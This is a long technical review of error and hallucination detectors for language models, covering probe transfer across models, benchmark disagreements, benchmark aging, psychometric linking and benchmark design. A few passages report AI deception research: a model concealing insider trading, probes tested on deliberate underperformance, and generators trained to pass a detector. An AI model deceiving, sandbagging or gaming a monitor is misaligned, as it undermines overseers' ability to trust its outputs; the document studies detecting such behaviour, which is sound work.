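Researchers could save work by training a probe on text that already has labels, even if the probe is meant to monitor the model it is attached to. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. This is the most direct comparison for factual errors, but it tests probes on only one model.

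*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found a small advantage for a model's own text in a related task. An activation oracle is a language model trained to interpret another model's activations, partly by predicting the text before or after them. When the researchers trained the oracle on the studied model's own reasoning instead of web pages, its score rose from 0.244 to 0.274 (where 0 is chance). They attribute the gain to the next words of a web page often being predictable from the preceding words, which lets the oracle ignore what the model's activations represent. But reasoning also differs from web pages in style and subject, so authorship may not account for the whole gain.

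Work on deception gives mixed results for probes trained on scripted text. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play, then tested them on responses in which Llama 3.3 70B itself behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. These scores are weak evidence about probes for errors, because a model that deceives may represent the truth internally while writing something else, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake may have no such conflict for a probe to detect.

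In the LessWrong post *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different*, five small models processed stored responses from another model. The probes ranked deliberate underperformance as less deceptive than honest answers, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. Scores this far below 0.5 mean the probes consistently responded to some difference, but in the wrong direction. The author suspects that they responded to format, because the role-play data was free dialogue and the underperformance data was multiple-choice. Averaging activations over the whole response may have made the probes sensitive to that difference.

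### Moving a probe to another model's activations

A probe trained on one model usually fails on another. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, trained three standard kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, whose activation vectors have the same length. Each probe did well on the model it was trained on but performed close to chance on the other two.

Two models can represent the same information with different activations. Suppose an error's activations are (3, 0) in model X and (0, 3) in model Y. A probe trained on X, with weights of 1 and 0, scores the error 3 in X but 0 in Y. But the distance between the error and a neutral token at (0, 0) is 3 in both models, so a detector that uses distances could work on both.

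The paper's proposed detector, CHORD, builds on this idea. It divides the activations from several tokens and layers into blocks and gives a neural network information about how the blocks relate, including how far apart and how similar they are. During training, it repeatedly sets aside one of the training models and favours changes that also help on that model.

The main test used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and seven benchmarks, including factual questions, mathematics and programming. The researchers trained the detector, CHORD, on two families and tested it on the third. Its average AUROC was 0.804. InterrogateLLM, which tries to reconstruct the question from the answer, was the best method that needed no training, with an average of 0.715. The averages for four ordinary probes ranged from 0.498 to 0.518.

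CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average fell when either of its main components was removed, to 0.708 without the network that compares blocks and to 0.727 without the special training procedure. On short programming problems, its lead over InterrogateLLM was only about 0.04.

Another experiment helps explain why the ordinary probes failed. When the researchers kept the model the same and tested on a benchmark left out of training, those probes had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68. This suggests that the probes learned useful signs of error, but that the signs were tied to one model's activations. Neither experiment changed both the model and the benchmark at once.

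*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents GURI, a detector that avoids the problem by not using activations. Instead, it uses the ten most probable tokens at each step of the answer and their probabilities. The tokens themselves matter because a model that splits its probability between "1912" and "1913" is more likely to be making an error than one that splits it the same way between "film" and "movie". GURI assigns each token's text a fixed random code, so "1912" has the same code for every model.

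The researchers tested transfer among three open models on three sets of questions, for 18 combinations of training model, test model and question set. GURI beat a similar probability-only detector in 17 of them, by an average of 0.11 to 0.14 in AUROC depending on the question set. In five combinations, it also beat a probability-only detector trained on the test model's own answers. GURI can also be trained for some closed models, and its average AUROC on GPT-4.1 was 0.718, compared with 0.674 for the probability-only detector.

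The labels may account for part of GURI's advantage. An answer is labelled correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, even inside another word, so a reference answer of "no" would match "know" or "another". A detector with access to the words the model considered could learn which questions are likely to get answers that pass this rule, and that shortcut would work on every model whose answers are labelled the same way.

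### Why do results on RAGTruth disagree?

The high scores in *Grounding Probes* conflict with those of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who tested 22 methods on RAGTruth and reported AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. Their results table has two exceptions, at 0.39 and 0.78, but most methods did no better than guessing.

Earlier scores on RAGTruth were also less impressive than they seemed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model relies on the supplied passage and how much on its own stored knowledge. ReDeEP's AUROC on Llama 2 7B's answers was 0.73 for the whole benchmark, but 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text.

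The overall score was higher because models make far more errors when writing from structured data. A rule that flags only data-to-text answers, and flags all of them, had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's. A probe can easily learn this rule because structured data has a distinctive format, which a linear probe identified perfectly.

The probes in *Grounding Probes* could use the same shortcut. In its test set, the error rates for the three tasks range from 17.8% to 64.3%, so a detector that recognised only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73. One that recognised only the generator would score about 0.72. The best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 overall to an average of 0.859 within tasks and 0.857 within generators. Holding both constant might lower it further, but the shortcut doesn't explain most of the probe's performance.

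Several differences between the studies could explain the remaining conflict with Hussain and Kantarcioglu. The table compares the studies and labels the one with 22 methods "DRIFT".

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | 400 | 15,090 |
| Test answers | 100 | 2,700 |
| Reader | Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 16 bits |
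| Activations used | Differences between four upper layers, averaged over the answer | One middle layer, averaged over the answer |
| Numbers per answer given to the probe | 49,164 | 512 |
| AUROC | 0.47 | 0.879 to 0.894 |

The small test set can't explain the gap. With 100 answers split about 30 to 70 between the two labels, random guessing would usually get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62. A probe whose true AUROC was 0.85 would almost never score 0.47.

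The small training set is a better explanation. When Rathmayr and colleagues used all of a reader's activations at the default settings, one probe separated its 15,090 training answers almost perfectly, but the test AUROCs were only 0.786 to 0.851. The probes had partly memorised the training answers. Reducing the activations to 512 numbers, or penalising large weights more heavily, largely fixed this. The risk of memorisation is much greater with only 400 training answers and 49,164 numbers for each.

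However, DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench with a similarly small training set, so having few examples is not always a problem, although HaluBench may offer easier cues. The compressed reader is an unlikely cause, because DRIFT used the same one on HaluBench.

How the probe pools the activations also matters. In *Grounding Probes*, averaging over the answer beat reading a single token by at least 0.07. SAPLMA uses only the last token, which could help explain its 0.46 in the study of 22 methods, but DRIFT averages over the answer and did equally badly.

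Another possible cause is a mismatch between answers and labels. RAGTruth's human labels apply to stored answers from six 2023 models, none of which is Llama 3.3 70B, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a benchmark on which the tested model responds freely. If Llama wrote new answers, the labels would not apply to them, and even a good detector could score near 0.5. If it read the stored answers, the small training set is the more likely cause. Training the probe from *Grounding Probes* on 400 randomly chosen answers would show how much the size of the training set matters.

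The near-chance result also conflicts with the results of Dubanowska and colleagues, whose simple linear probes on Llama 2 7B scored 0.64 to 0.69 within the three tasks. The study of 22 methods also reports two different AUROCs for DRIFT on the same medical benchmark, 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. On balance, probes can detect errors in RAGTruth, but about 0.86 is a fairer estimate of the best probe's score than 0.9.

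### New material can matter more than a new author

Changing the kind of answer often lowers a probe's performance more than changing the generator. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Changing the generator lowered the performance of their LoRA probes much less.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another set of questions about passages. All of the detectors scored close to chance. When both the model and the question set changed, GURI did no better on average than a simple measure of the target model's confidence.

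The probes in *Grounding Probes* did better in the paper's own HaluEval tests, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Answer length may have helped on question answering. Wrong answers in HaluEval tend to be longer, and length alone has an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, so a probe could have learned to use length on one benchmark and benefited from it on the other. Length explains little of the probe's overall success on RAGTruth, where comparing only answers of similar length lowered its AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. The paper reports no such check for HaluEval.

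### Mostly similar generators

These studies are evidence that different models' errors share some signals. A probe on one model can often find errors in another model's answers to similar tasks, and CHORD's results suggest that the activations of different model families also share some signals.

But most of the tests compare generators of similar age and size. RAGTruth's six generators all date from 2023. The five models in the crossed test by Obeso and colleagues have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the three in GURI's transfer tests have 3 to 12 billion. CHORD covers newer models, but its largest also has 70 billion parameters. None of these tests shows how well a probe trained on small open models would detect errors by a leading commercial model of 2026.

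The lower scores on larger generators' answers suggest that the transfer would be worse. The best probe in *Grounding Probes* also had its two lowest AUROCs on answers by GPT-4 (0.811) and GPT-3.5 (0.824). These estimates are imprecise because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers contained errors.

A threshold may also transfer badly even when the ranking of answers is still useful. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 was 0.763 on the whole test set but about 0.40 on answers from each of the two OpenAI models. Part of this drop is unavoidable because F1 falls when errors are rare. But Rathmayr and colleagues also found that the probe's probabilities were less accurate when the error rate differed from the overall 34.9%. They advise users whose error rate differs from RAGTruth's to set their own threshold, which requires some labelled answers from the new generator.

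## How long do a benchmark's results hold as models improve?

Most of the probe studies used generators of similar age, so their results may not hold for later models. Researchers in automatic summarisation met this problem early because they used the same human judgements for about a decade while the summarising systems changed.

### Early warnings from summarisation

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) examined metrics, the formulas that researchers use to score summaries. Each metric compares a system's summary with one that a person wrote, and a good metric should rank systems as human judges do. Researchers had often chosen between metrics using human judgements from the TAC summarisation contests, such as those of 2008 and 2009.

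Bhandari and colleagues collected new judgements on 25 more recent systems that had each summarised the same 100 news articles. Crowd workers checked which facts from the reference summary appeared in each system's version. MoverScore and JS-2, the best metrics on the old data, did poorly on the new data. Their correlation with the human scores was about 0.1 for the 11 systems that copy sentences from the article. ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that two texts share, did best overall.

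These metrics measure how much of the content a summary covers, not whether it contains errors. The task also changed along with the systems, since TAC systems summarised several documents at once, while the newer ones summarised single articles.

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, studied error detection directly by combining nine sets of human-labelled summaries and sorting them by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest systems did not use the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group used early versions of it, and the newest were fine-tuned models such as BART and T5. The table shows balanced accuracy on summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

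| Detector | Oldest systems | Early Transformers | Newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| Average of all nine detectors | 72.6% | 66.9% | 59.8% |

The error detector QAFactEval scored 15 points higher than QuestEval on summaries from the oldest systems, but two points lower on summaries from the newest. The oldest systems wrote 70% of the test summaries, so a combined score would have mostly reflected how well the detectors caught those systems' errors, which included obvious faults such as repetition. Tang and colleagues concluded that much of the recent progress in error detection had been on summaries from outdated systems.

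The pattern was less clear on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. QAFactEval did better there on the newest systems (65.9%) than on the oldest (60.5%), and ChatGPT did best on the middle group. Different teams labelled the nine sets, so some of the differences may come from the labelling.

The ranking on the newest summaries is also uncertain. When the researchers used a single threshold for each detector instead of a separate one for each dataset, QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2% and SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0%. The results are stronger evidence that the old leads did not last than that any one detector had become the best.

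### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

Hard2Verify, the olympiad benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, seems to show a much larger fall. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in its 200 solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (one trained to score each step of a solution), scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. A prompted Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

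It would be natural to blame the stronger generators, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 12 Qwen and Llama models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Questions | School to olympiad level | Recent olympiad-level problems |
| Open-ended questions | 10.3% | 78.5% |

The solutions in Hard2Verify are also much longer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found that the longest olympiad solution in ProcessBench is about as long as the median solution in Hard2Verify.

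Length matters because both scores measure whether the detector can identify the first wrong step. Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones, and always reports the first step it flags. If a solution's first error is in step 3, the detector must pass two correct steps and then flag the third, which has a probability of 0.95² × 0.6 = 54%. If the first error is in step 9, the probability is 0.95⁸ × 0.6 = 40%. The detector's chance of accepting a fully correct solution falls from 81% with four steps to 54% with twelve. The benchmark score, which is the harmonic mean of the rates for finding the first error and accepting correct solutions, would fall from 65 to 46 even though the detector judges individual steps equally well.

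The detailed results suggest that locating the first error was a large part of the difficulty. The Qwen checker flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 28%. It also flagged 44% of the fully correct solutions. These percentages are consistent with a test on about 100 solutions, of which only 18 were correct, so the false alarm rate is imprecise. Still, the 78% detection rate suggests that the checker noticed many of the strong models' errors.

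Grading standards can matter as well. Hard2Verify's annotators marked a step as wrong if its justification was inadequate, even when its conclusion was true. Pandit and colleagues point out that process reward models instead learn whether a step could lead to the right final answer.

A detector's measured accuracy can fall when its standard for a correct proof differs from the graders'. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge olympiad proofs that people had already graded. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% on the same proofs and labels. The stricter prompt made models reject more correct proofs. In Hard2Verify, the detectors are probably more lenient than the annotators, accepting arguments that the annotators considered incomplete.

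Another possible cause is that detectors had an unfair advantage on ProcessBench. *Reasoning Jury* notes that the benchmark's problems have been public for years and that developers widely use them for training. A detector may therefore recall the correct solution instead of checking the one it is given. Hard2Verify mostly avoids this by using problems from 2024 and 2025.

The results for separate generators give cleaner evidence, because all three generators share an answer format, a grading standard and a pool of questions. All three detectors caught the errors of Claude, the weakest generator, most easily. But the Qwen checker is not one of these detectors, so the comparison can't show how much of its 41-point fall came from the generators.

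The labeling complicates even this comparison, because annotators marked every step that relied on an earlier error as wrong. A generator that makes an early error therefore produces many wrong steps, and a detector that spots the first can easily flag the rest. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were fully correct, so the labeling may have made its errors look easier to catch.

A better test would have ProcessBench's generators answer Hard2Verify's questions and have the same annotators grade both sets of solutions. If the Qwen checker did well on the older models' solutions, the change in generators would be the likely cause of its lower score on Hard2Verify. If it did badly on those too, the cause would more likely be the questions, the format or the grading. Hard2Verify shows that a high score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee success on difficult proofs, but without such a test it doesn't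 show how quickly scores decline as generators improve.

### Do detectors ever carry over to new models?

Some detectors keep their accuracy on answers from models that were absent from their training data. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a detector that gives each token a probability of being part of an error. The researchers trained it on about 49,000 mathematical answers, all by GPT-4o-mini, and report that it remained robust on answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B.

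TokenHD was much worse at finding the wrong tokens in flawed mathematical answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash than in those from GPT-4o-mini, with an F1 of 41.4 compared with 64.6. The researchers then added Gemini's mathematical answers, along with programming answers by both models, to the training data, but F1 on Gemini's mathematics rose only to 42.5. The lack of Gemini answers in the original training data therefore probably explains little of the gap. Gemini's errors may be harder to locate, or they may take up fewer tokens, which tends to lower F1 by itself.

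*HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements that Qwen3 32B had injected into peer reviews of scientific papers. The detectors' F1 generally changed by no more than 0.05 when Mistral Small 3.1 or Llama 3.3 70B injected the errors instead. But all three models followed the same procedure and list of error types, so their errors were probably similar.

*HalluPeer* also tests a detector trained on the injected errors on 1,161 real reviews. The detector flagged all 20 reviews with genuine errors, but it also raised about 250 false alarms, a rate of 22.1%. Because only 20 reviews had errors, the true detection rate could be as low as about 83%.

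Neither study tests how detectors perform over time. TokenHD's four generators came out within about a year of one another, and *HalluPeer* prompted its models to produce errors. The results are evidence that a detector can transfer between models of roughly the same generation.

### A comparison with detecting AI-written text

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on text from successive versions of models, 29 versions in seven families. The detectors were meant to distinguish AI text from human writing, not to find errors. One popular detector, Fast-DetectGPT, had an AUROC of 0.91 on text from the March 2024 version of Claude Haiku and 0.65 on text from the October 2024 version.

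To summarise such changes, they compare each later version with a base version:

score = 100 × average change in AUROC / (1 + standard deviation of the changes).

If AUROC falls by 0.11 on one later version and by 0.26 on another, the average change is −0.185, the standard deviation is 0.075 and the score is −17.2. The measure is flawed because the standard deviation is in the denominator, so an erratic decline gets a slightly better score than a steady decline of the same average size. Reporting the average and the spread separately would avoid this.

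The fall from 0.91 to 0.65 does not predict what will happen to error detectors, because authorship detectors depend on differences between human and machine writing, which can shrink when a developer changes a model's style. An error detector that has the right date can still catch a wrong one, whatever the style. *EvoBench* is more relevant to error detectors that rely on the style cues described earlier, since a new model version could remove those cues without making fewer mistakes.

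The design Yu and colleagues used would also work for error detection. Successive model versions from one developer would answer the same questions, and the same annotators would label the answers. They also found that training a detector on the first version of a model family significantly improved its performance on later versions. Error detectors might benefit in the same way, but that would need a separate test.

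### Linking old and new versions of a test

Exam boards have a similar problem when they replace an exam's questions. A score of 60 on a hard version may reflect more ability than 65 on an easy one. Psychometricians deal with this through linking, which puts scores from different versions on the same scale. Linking requires some examinees to take both versions or some questions to appear in both.

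The common examinees in a detector benchmark could be a fixed panel of detectors that judge both the old and the new errors. Since the detectors stay the same, any change in their results comes from the errors. In this invented example, the last column uses the log-odds introduced earlier.

| Panel member | Old errors caught | New errors caught | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% | 0.98 |
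| Q | 70% | 47% | 0.97 |
| R | 60% | 36% | 0.98 |

The new errors are harder by about 0.98 in log-odds. Suppose a newer detector has judged only the new errors and caught 73% of them, a log-odds of 0.99. Adding 0.98 gives 1.97, so we would expect it to catch about 88% of the old errors. Without the panel, someone might compare its 73% with P's old 80% and conclude that it was worse than P, when it is considerably better.

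The calculation works only if the new errors are harder by about the same amount for every detector. The summarisation results suggest that this is not always true. Between the oldest and newest systems, the log-odds of balanced accuracy fell by 0.93 for QAFactEval, 0.46 for SummaC-Conv and 0.07 for QuestEval, so no single correction would fit all three. In that case, a benchmark's makers would have to report the old and new results separately, because the detectors' ranking depends on which systems made the errors.

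One advantage of using detectors rather than people as common examinees is that a model with fixed weights doesn't learn or tire between tests. The weights, prompt and settings must stay the same, which favours open models, since companies can change or withdraw commercial ones. The panel of detectors should cover several model families and a wide range of ability. A detector that catches almost nothing on the new form is of little use. For example, Llama 3.3 70B identified the first error in only 2 of 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify. The panel must also judge correct answers from both forms, because detectors may raise false alarms more or less often on the new one.

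With common items, the makers of a benchmark instead keep some old items in the new form, as anchors, and compare how different detectors do on them. If newer detectors' log-odds are 0.5 higher on the anchors, that 0.5 is an estimate of how much better they are. Any further difference on the other items reflects a change in difficulty.

Anchors can change too, which psychometricians call item drift. A question may become easier because its answer has entered the training data, or a once-correct answer may now be wrong because the facts have changed. To check for drift, researchers look for anchors whose difficulty changed by a different amount from the rest. If most became about 0.5 easier and one became 3 easier, that one has probably drifted and should no longer serve as an anchor. This is a test for differential item functioning, with time periods as the groups.

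The check can't reveal a leak that affects all the anchors equally, because the result looks like a general improvement in ability. This is a serious risk with ProcessBench. Keeping the anchors private would reduce it, as would using a panel of detectors older than the benchmark, since their training data can't contain its labels.

### What would justify a forecast?

Linking compares errors that people have already collected. Predicting how a detector will do on an unreleased model's errors takes further assumptions, but researchers can test whether similar predictions would have worked in the past. They would develop the detector and set its threshold using only answers from models released before a chosen date, then test it on answers from later models. Leaving out each generator in turn, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, is an easier test, because the training data can include answers from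 models newer than the one left out.

If detection falls steadily as generators improve, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, a regression may help:

log-odds of catching an error = a + b × generator's capability.

A generator's capability could be measured by its score on a separate set of questions, but the measure needs to be chosen carefully. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,509 steps by AI agents with tools such as web search. The weakest of their five generators, Qwen3 4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. A regression that measured capability by the share of correct steps would overrate this model.

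Their design suits this kind of regression, since all five generators attempted the same 200 tasks and 20 detectors then judged the steps. But five generators are very few for a forecast. The usual margin of error for a prediction at capability x is

± t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / S],

where n is the number of generators, m is their average capability and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. The number s measures how far individual generators typically lie from the fitted line, and t depends on n.

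Suppose four generators have capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the fitted detection rate falls from 73% to 45% across them. The fitted line predicts a rate of 35% for a new generator with a capability of 4. If the residual standard deviation between generators is 0.3 in log-odds, the 95% prediction interval runs from 7% to 81%, which is almost useless. With twelve generators spread evenly over the same range and the same fitted line, the interval runs from 19% to 57%. Collecting more answers from the original four would help much less, because it would not show how much generators of equal capability differ.

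These intervals also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. A new training method could change the trend, for example by teaching models to check their work and remove the errors that detectors used to catch. The kinds of error may change as well. In Kong and colleagues' study of university-level proofs, a wrong overall approach accounted for 43.6% of GPT-5.5's failures and 27.1% of those by the weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Faulty reasoning steps accounted for 27.7% and 45.8%, respectively. If a detector catches one kind of error more often than the other, its overall detection rate will change with the mix.

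A developer might also train the new generator to satisfy the detector. Training would then favour wrong answers that the detector accepts, and results from generators trained in other ways would poorly predict the detector's performance on the new one. A forecast is therefore safest when it covers a short time and the new generator is trained similarly to those in the data and is only slightly more capable. Testers should replace the forecast with a measurement once they have labelled answers from the new model.

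### Benchmarks with 2026 models

Much of the recent work tests new detectors on answers from older generators. The five generators in *AgentProcessBench* date from 2025. Naik and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as detectors, but on existing collections of proofs. Kong and colleagues collected 888 newer proofs, but their description of the collection process identifies the generators only as "various top-tier LLMs", so the results can't be regressed on generator capability.

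*TCS-BENCH* (2026) names its generators, which include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and has them write research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. It was designed to rank the generators, and an automatic verifier decides which proofs are right, so a detector benchmark built on these proofs would need new labels. The code review study by Xiang and colleagues also used 2026 models, but it had only 43 failing programs.

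Errors are difficult to collect from strong models. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 answered questions about stroke care in June 2026 with no recorded hallucinations or critical mistakes. Testers therefore need harder questions, but then the questions and the models answering them change together, as they did between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Separating the effects of these changes requires some overlap between the old and new tests.

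## How should a detector benchmark be built and reported?

Before collecting any answers, a benchmark's makers need to decide how people will use the scores. A ranking of detectors by general ability needs answers from many generators, with no single model family dominating. A test of whether a detector is good enough to check a particular model needs that model's answers. If the detector is the same model, its own answers should stay in, because any effect of judging its own answers will also occur in use.

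A benchmark's makers should publish its intended use and the uses that its scores don't support. Li and colleagues do this for OpenHalDet, which they intend for controlled comparisons of detectors and not for approving a detector for high-stakes use.

### How many generators?

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variation in scores into its sources and uses the result to plan a test. Robert Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an invented writing test, in which several raters mark each student's essays on several topics. A student's average score depends on which topics and raters are used. In the example, topics cause more of this variation than raters, so adding a topic improves the test more than adding a rater.

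Topics and raters are facets, meaning conditions of the test that could have been different. The universe of generalization is all the conditions that the conclusions should cover. Researchers first estimate how much variance each facet causes (a G study), then calculate the error of different designs (a D study). When scores are averages over several conditions, researchers divide each variance by the number of conditions.

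In a detector benchmark, the generators are a facet. Suppose a detector's average detection rate is p, its rate varies between generators with a standard deviation of s, and the benchmark has N wrong answers spread evenly over G generators. The standard error of its score is then about

√[s² / G + p(1 − p) / N].

The first term is the uncertainty from the choice of generators, and the second is from the choice of answers. If s is 6 percentage points and p is near 50%, 900 wrong answers from one generator give a standard error of √(36 + 2.8), or about 6.2 points. Collecting 9,000 wrong answers from the same generator only reduces it to 6.0 points, but collecting 900 across six generators reduces it to 3.0.

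| Generators | Standard error with 900 wrong answers | With 9,000 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 3.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the American standards agency NIST (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A detector's margin of error likewise depends on whether the result is meant to apply only to the generators tested or also to similar ones.

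Comparisons between detectors are more precise than the detection rates themselves, because a generator whose errors are hard for every detector to find lowers all the scores. Suppose that 27 of the 36 squared points of variance are common to all detectors and the other 9, which include any own-model effect, are specific to each one. The choice of generator then contributes √(2 × 9), or 4.2 points, to the standard error of the gap between two detectors with one generator, and 1.7 points with six.

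Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same kind of limit in benchmarks where LLM judges rate the answers of AI systems. The judges were the facet of interest there. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the systems' ranking can't exceed

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges ranking them differently).

For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, this limit was 0.80 across six current judges. It fell to 0.60 when the panel also included a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Anand concludes that a reliability figure has no definite meaning unless the judges it covers are specified, and the same applies to generators. The limit also depends on the scoring method, and it rose to 0.99 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving ratings.

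### Generators are not a random sample

The formula assumes that the generators are a random sample of the models of interest, but many models are related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and pointed out that many of them are modified versions of a few base models.

If the generators come in families of m models, and r is the correlation between detection rates within a family, the first term of the formula becomes

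s² / G × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If six generators come from two families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the between-generator variance term doubles. The standard error for 900 answers is then 3.8 points, the same as with three unrelated generators.

The estimate of s is also uncertain. If the makers estimate it at 6 points from six generators, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors that will vary in use. A pilot with a few generators can show whether s is large, but not exactly how many generators the benchmark needs.

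A sample of today's models cannot include future ones, so the universe of generalization needs an end date. Predictions beyond that date need to be tested on later models, as described in the previous section.

Alternatively, the makers can treat the generators as fixed and limit their conclusions to the models listed. The first term then disappears, and 900 answers give a standard error of 1.7 points. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the effect of this choice with simulated ratings of short written requests. Treating three LLM raters as fixed instead of as a sample raised the reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same data. The higher figure is valid only for conclusions about those three raters.

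### Choosing and labelling the answers

Every detector should judge answers from every generator, because this crossed design lets researchers separate the own-model effect from difficulty. Brennan gives another reason for crossing, which is that researchers can use the results to calculate the error of many other designs, including those that need fewer ratings because not every rater marks every essay.

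The generators should all answer the same questions, preferably several times each. The benchmark's makers can then publish a separate score for the questions that every generator sometimes gets wrong, which are the ones Zhou and colleagues used.

Matching reduces precision somewhat, because six generators' wrong answers to the same 150 questions contain less information than 900 wrong answers to different questions. If a fifth of the variance between answers comes from the question, the standard error in the earlier example rises from 3.0 to 3.4 points.

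Margins of error should be calculated by treating answers to the same question as a group. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 as a marker of science answers, the error rate was 4.7%. Resampling whole questions gave a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would give about 3.7% to 5.7%, less than half as wide.

The people or program labelling the answers should be independent of the detectors, because a detector that shares the labeller's mistakes gains an unfair advantage. Annotators also shouldn't see the detectors' verdicts or the generators' names.

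If a detector was trained on labelled answers, the test should include answers from model families that were entirely absent from its training data. The developers should also set the detector's threshold without using answers from those families.

### Running the detectors and publishing the results

Each detector's prompt is another source of variation in its scores. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares four models by a probe's scores under 36 prompt templates. Adding questions could raise the reliability of the comparison to at most 0.02, while adding templates could raise it to 0.54.

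Repeating the same prompt is less useful than varying the model and prompt. In Kishore's simulated data, five runs of one model with one prompt had a reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.88 for single runs of two models with two prompts each. Repeated runs can also be misleading. Anand found that a service was returning stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

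The published results should include a detection rate and a false alarm rate for every pair of detector and generator. Readers can then recalculate the averages for the generators they use.

A ranking should appear in two versions, one covering all the generators and one covering only those unrelated to any of the ranked detectors. Leaving out only each detector's own model from its average isn't enough, because the detectors would then be tested on different sets of generators, and a detector whose own model made unusually hard errors would get an easier test than the others.

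The benchmark and every detector should each have a version number and a date. Kishore recommends recording model versions and access dates and keeping the raw outputs, because companies change their models without notice. Anand audited papers that compared systems using LLM judges and found that only 39% of them specified the judge's version.

The makers should also decide in advance when to replace the benchmark and how many old answers to keep as a link between versions. Otherwise, they might add or drop generators after seeing how the change affects a favoured detector.

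### A specimen report

This invented benchmark tests two LLM detectors, A and B. The models behind them also wrote some of the answers, as did generators P to U, which come from six other developers.

| | |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, completed on 1 December 2026 |
| Supported use | Ranking detectors of mathematical errors in answers by models released in 2026 |
| Unsupported uses | Approving a detector for an unlisted model; predicting results for later models |
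| Answers | 100 wrong and 100 correct answers per generator to a shared set of questions, with natural errors only |
| Labels | Two mathematicians per answer, unaware of the generator and the detectors' verdicts, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Detectors | Fixed versions, each run with three prompts; thresholds set on answers from other model families |
| Next version | June 2027, with four new generators and a fifth of the old answers, which stay private |

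| Generator | A: detection rate | A: false alarm rate | B: detection rate | B: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own model | 35% | 4% | 55% | 9% |
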